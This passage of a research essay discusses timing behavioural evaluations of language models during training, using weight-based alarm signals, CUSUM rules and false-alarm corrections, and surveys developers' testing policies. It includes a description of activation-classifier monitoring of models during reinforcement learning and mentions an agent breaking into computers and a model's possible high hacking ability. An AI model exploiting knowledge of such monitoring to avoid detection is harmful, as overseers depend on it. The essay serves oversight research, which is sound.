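Mainali and Teixeira suggest using their measures to time behavioural tests but don't explain how. The steps below combine methods from the experiments on small transformers, grokking and language models. Those experiments support individual steps but not the procedure as a whole.

### A procedure

1. Choose signals that need only current and past weights, which rules out subspace distance. A reasonable set is the loss on fixed held-out text, split by kind of text, the norm and effective rank of each head's QK and OV products, and critical sharpness. Log the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data mixture alongside them.
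2. Set the logging interval by the shortest event worth catching. To get five measurements inside an event that lasts 1 percent of training, you need 500 measurements over the run. In a run of 143,000 steps, that is one every 286 steps.
3. Establish a baseline. Measure how much each signal varies during a stretch after warm-up when nobody changes the settings, or in a smaller run with the same schedule.
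4. Write down the alarm rule before looking at any behavioural results. It should state the smoothing, the threshold, and how close to an alarm a change in behaviour must come to count as a match.
5. When the alarm goes off, start saving checkpoints more often. Test both the current model and the last checkpoint from before the alarm, since only a comparison can reveal a change.
6. Run the same tests at fixed times as well, whether or not there has been an alarm.

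Fixing the rule in advance matters because the threshold can determine the result, as it did in Wang, Ying and Kanamori's grokking experiments. Someone who chose a threshold after seeing the test scores could make almost any signal look good.

Testing at fixed times lets us count the events that the alarm missed. Suppose 20 tests divide a run into 20 intervals, and behaviour changed in eight of them. If the alarm went off in six of those eight, it missed two events. But if it went off in 10 of the 20 intervals overall, it would have matched about four of the eight by chance, so six matches are weaker evidence for the signal than they first appear.

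Live logging is practical at least for small networks. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) describes software that records gradient and curvature statistics during training. Its lightest setting records quantities such as the gradient norm, the size of each update and the distance from the starting weights. The next setting adds the trace of the Hessian, and the fullest adds its largest eigenvalue. With any of the three, training takes well under twice as long as it would without the software. For a large model, even a much smaller slowdown would use a lot of extra compute, so it makes sense to log norms often and calculate the rest only at checkpoints.

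The same work gives a reason to log each layer separately. Schneider and colleagues compared two image classifiers, one of which trained considerably worse. The two networks' gradients looked similar when plotted for the whole network, because layers near the output had far more weights and dominated the plot. Plots of individual layers showed that many gradients were practically zero in several layers of the worse network.

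### Alarm rules

| Rule | When the alarm goes off | Suitable signals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of baseline | The signal passes, say, ten times its early median | Those that can grow many times over, such as the commutator defect | Depends on which stretch serves as the baseline |
| Plateau | The smoothed slope crosses zero | Those that rise and fall in stages, such as the LLC | Detects a turn only after it has happened |
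| Change-point test | Departures from a forecast add up to more than a set limit | Those that shift slightly but lastingly | Needs a good forecast of the normal trend |
| Agreement of two signals | Both go off within a set number of steps | Those with different weaknesses | Misses events that affect only one of them |

A multiple of the baseline does not work for effective rank, which might fall from 40 to 30 during an event and can never rise above the size of the matrix. A change-point test suits it better. One common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each measurement, calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which the signal exceeds its forecast, and update a running total:

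S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when S passes 5. Reversing the sign of z makes it detect a fall instead of a rise. If the signal shifts upward by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by about 0.5 per measurement and reaches the limit after about ten. Noise alone sets off the alarm about once in 940 measurements. Testing each measurement separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would require a threshold of z = 3.07 and take about 50 measurements to detect the same shift.

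These figures assume independent noise around an accurate forecast. Training curves drift constantly, so the forecast has to follow them, for example by extending a line through the last 20 measurements. If the forecast adapts too quickly, it also follows the shift that the test is supposed to detect.

Requiring two signals to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the signals are independent. If each gives a false alarm at 1 percent of checkpoints, both will do so at the same checkpoint only 0.01 percent of the time. But the requirement also misses more events. If each signal detects 80 percent of events, both will detect only 64 percent. Signals also often aren't independent. A cut in the learning rate can move the weight norm, the sharpness and the overlap between successive checkpoints together, so agreement among these three is weak evidence of learning. The effective rank of a head's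 QK product and the loss on one kind of held-out text are a better pair.

Research on a related problem, predicting when a network will stop being able to learn new tasks, gives some evidence for combining signals. Baveja and colleagues found counterexamples to every indicator they examined on its own, including the rank of the Hessian, the weight norm and the gradient norm. The gradient norm, for instance, fell in a network that failed but fell faster in one that kept learning. Their best predictor added the noise in the gradients to the fluctuations in sharpness and used the total to set a limit on the step size, so a large rise in either could trigger a warning. This catches more failures than a rule that requires both signals to agree, but it also gives the false alarms of both. They tested it on a two-layer network memorising random labels for images of digits, which is very different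 from a language model.

### False alarms from checking many matrices

A large model has thousands of matrices to check, and some will look unusual at any given checkpoint. In a hypothetical example, a team checks 2,000 matrices at 500 checkpoints, for a total of a million checks. Without a learning event, the matrices' scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The run contains 20 learning events, each raising one matrix's score by 4 for two consecutive checkpoints.

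With a threshold of 3, a quiet matrix sets off a false alarm in 0.135 percent of checks. That adds up to about 1,350 false alarms, or 2.7 per checkpoint. About 93 percent of checkpoints would have at least one, so the team would be testing the model almost continuously.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of checks. To keep that risk at about 5 percent for the whole run, each check may have a false-alarm rate of only 5 in 100 million. This raises the threshold to 5.33, well above the typical score during a real event.

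| Score must exceed the threshold at | Threshold | Expected false alarms | Events detected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 3.00 | 1,350 | 19.5 |
| One checkpoint | 4.26 | 10 | 12.7 |
| One checkpoint | 5.33 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| Two checkpoints in a row | 2.73 | 10 | 16.1 |
| Two checkpoints in a row | 3.51 | 0.05 | 9.5 |

The full correction misses 16 of the 19.5 events that the uncorrected rule would detect. It is too strict here, because a false alarm only wastes one round of tests. Accepting ten false alarms is more sensible. With that allowance, requiring two high scores in a row detects about 16 events instead of 13, but the improvement disappears for events that affect only one checkpoint.

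CUSUM also needs a correction, because its usual limit of 5 would give about 1,070 false alarms over the million checks. Raising the limit to about 9.7 reduces them to ten, but detecting a lasting shift of one standard deviation then takes about 20 checkpoints instead of about 10.

The team can also make fewer checks by monitoring only the average score for each layer. If a layer has 64 matrices, averaging divides the noise by 8. A rise of 1 in all 64 scores then raises the average by 8 of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But if only one matrix's score rises, even by 4, the average rises by half a standard deviation, which is too little to detect.

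In real runs, smoothing makes successive scores alike, so two high scores in a row occur by chance more often than the table shows. Training curves also produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. A threshold based on comparison runs in which no event occurs avoids both problems. It is the level that a run's highest score exceeds in only one run in 20. Finding it takes at least 20 runs, which few teams could afford except with small models, and a threshold from small models may not suit a large one.

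### Alarms caused by the training settings

Some alarms reflect a real change in the signal that is unrelated to a new ability. Most of the usual causes show up in the training log.

| Possible cause | Effect on the signals | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up or decay of the learning rate | Changes sharpness and norms, and makes successive checkpoints look more or less alike | Plot the signal beside the learning rate; continue a copy of the run at a constant rate |
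| New data mixture | Shifts the training loss and the gradients, because the new text is easier or harder | Calculate the loss on the same held-out text before and after |
| New batch size | Changes the noise in the loss and gradients, and the sharpness at which training becomes unstable | Measure the signal with one fixed batch size on both sides of the change |
| Weight decay | Shrinks norms, sometimes without affecting the output | Compare the model's outputs on fixed inputs; see whether effective rank changed too |
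| Loss spike | Bends the loss curve sharply up and then down | See whether the loss returns to its earlier trend; go back to a checkpoint before the spike and skip the batches that led to it |
| Restart from a checkpoint | Can reset the optimiser's running averages or change the order of the data | Compare the alarm with the log of restarts; recalculate the signal from the saved weights |

The most informative check is to branch the run by training two copies from the last checkpoint before the setting changed, one with the change and one without, for a few hundred steps. If the signal moves only in the copy with the change, the setting was responsible. This takes a lot of computation for a very large model, but far less than a second full run.

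Even when a changed setting explains the signal, the change may have caused real learning and altered the model's behaviour. Language models often improve quickly as the learning rate falls, and a new data mixture is supposed to teach the model something. A planned change to the data or the learning rate is therefore a good time to test the model, and the test can be scheduled in advance without waiting for an alarm.

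Errors in preparing the data are harder to spot because they leave nothing in the log. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, a programmer feeds a classifier images with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The images look the same in ordinary plotting software, and training doesn't fail outright, but a plot of the individual gradients shows the mistake at once because their scale is very different.

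### Jumps created by the test score

The behavioural test can also cause the opposite error, because its score can jump when nothing sudden has happened to the model. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. They found that two such scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. When the researchers scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a steady improvement.

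They compared models of different sizes, but the same thing can happen during a single run. Suppose a model's accuracy on each token starts at 50 percent and rises by 1 percentage point every 1,000 steps, and its errors are independent. If answers are ten tokens long and every token has to be right, the score is 11 percent at step 30,000 and 60 percent at step 45,000, passing 50 percent near step 43,000. With four-token answers, it passes 50 percent near step 34,000. A researcher who dates the ability by when the score passes 50 percent gets two dates for one smooth improvement, and will count a missed event if no signal goes off at either date.

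A small test set can also make an ability seem absent after it has begun to grow. A model that gets 1 percent of questions right has a 37 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Jason Wei, whose work had popularised the idea of sudden abilities, replied that partial credit is often beside the point. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use. This is a fair objection if the question is when an ability becomes useful or dangerous. For example, an AI agent that needs ten correct steps to break into a computer may achieve nothing if it gets only nine right. But the objection does not show that anything sudden happens inside the model.

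Du and colleagues answered the claim about scoring more directly in 2024. They trained models of several sizes and tested them at checkpoints throughout training. On exam questions and school maths problems, scores stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then climbed. That level was about the same for every model size. On the multiple-choice tests, the pattern persisted when they scored the probability the model gave to the right answer. Scoring also can't explain the rise of in-context learning, because Olsson and colleagues measured it as a difference in average loss, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities.

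Both sides have a point, so it is useful to record two scores, one that requires a completely right answer and one that gives partial credit. A bend in both suggests a learning event. If only the strict score bends, we shouldn't expect an advance signal from the weights, but the partial-credit score may allow a forecast. Du and colleagues' finding also suggests testing a model when its loss reaches the level at which a smaller model gained the ability, which is simple and requires no geometric measurements. The two losses are comparable only if both models train on the same data, tokenized the same way.

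### When developers test models today

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models "as appropriate, before and during training" (*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, 2025). The phrase leaves the timing to each company.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that sign it must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation available when the model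 runs, or the tools the model can use, but it must describe and justify its choice. Depending on the results, it may have to assess the model more thoroughly, and it must always complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

The list is not exhaustive, so a company could add an alarm based on effective rank or loss curvature if it could justify the addition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a template for such a framework (2025) that also places trigger points throughout development, for both full and light evaluations. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

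At least one developer has moved away from testing at fixed intervals. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from October 2024 the company required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements to a finished model. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

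Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute gives few tests within one run. Suppose a new model will end with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, and that compute grows steadily during the run. The first test comes at 4 times the last model's compute, 40 percent of the way through. The second would come at 16 times, which the run never reaches.

The current version, from July 2026, sets no interval for tests during training. Anthropic instead publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed.

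OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, allows for risk assessment during development and describes automated tests that models go through before deployment. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, explains that the company wanted tests it could run more often because it can now improve a model without a major new training run. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise bases its assessments on early-warning evaluations, which test behaviour.

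OpenAI tightened its training rules in August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary can't be ruled out as a false alarm within 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the activity.

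Of these practices, this one is the most similar to tracking the signals in the experiments, since it runs continuously and uses the model's internals. But the classifiers are built to detect dangerous conduct, whereas effective rank or loss curvature would at best show that the model had learned something. The monitoring also takes a lot of computation, roughly 20 percent of what OpenAI uses to run the monitored models.

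None of these rules uses a geometric signal to decide when to test. They also have broader weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave developers a median score of 17 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

### The same budget with and without alarms

The value of an alarm depends on how many ordinary tests the same money would buy. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps and a round of tests covers fifty behaviours for $185, the rate from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. A budget of $3,700 then pays for 20 rounds. Assume that four learning events occur at random times and that a round of tests detects any event that happened before it.

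If all 20 rounds of testing run at fixed times, one every 5,000 steps, an event goes unnoticed for 2,500 steps on average. The alternative is to run ten at fixed times, one every 10,000 steps, and keep the other ten for alarms. In the table below, a true alarm leads to a test 500 steps after the event, and false alarms come at random times. Tests prompted by false alarms still help a little, because some follow an event that the signal missed.

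| Plan | Events that set off an alarm | Alarms | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fixed rounds | – | – | 2,500 |
| 10 fixed, 10 on alarm | 80% | 10 | 1,200 |
| 10 fixed, 10 on alarm | 40% | 10 | 2,500 |
| 10 fixed, 10 on alarm | None | 10 | 3,700 |
| 10 fixed, 10 on alarm | 80% | 32, of which the team tests 10 at random | 3,000 |

The signal has to catch about 40 percent of events to match the fixed schedule. A signal that catches 80 percent halves the delay, but that advantage disappears if it gives too many false alarms for the team to follow up. A signal unrelated to learning is worse than no signal, because tests at random times leave longer gaps than evenly spaced ones.

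The price of a test matters as much as the quality of the signal. Another $3,700 would pay for 40 fixed rounds and cut the average delay to 1,250 steps, about the same as the best alarm in the table. With tests this cheap, computing the signals and maintaining the software is worth at most $3,700. If each round instead needed outside experts and cost $50,000, the same signal would save about $1 million.

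The example also assumes that alarms coincide with events. An early warning is harder to use because a test immediately after the alarm finds nothing. In three of Xu's runs on nested brackets, the alarm went off at the same step and the networks generalised between 2,700 and 7,300 steps later. Testing every 1,000 steps across that range would take six rounds per alarm, so the ten reserved rounds would not cover two alarms. To use fewer rounds, the team can save 32 checkpoints after the alarm and wait for the next fixed test. If that test shows a change, the team can locate it in about five rounds by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining range. The team then learns when the change happened, but only after the fixed test has detected it.
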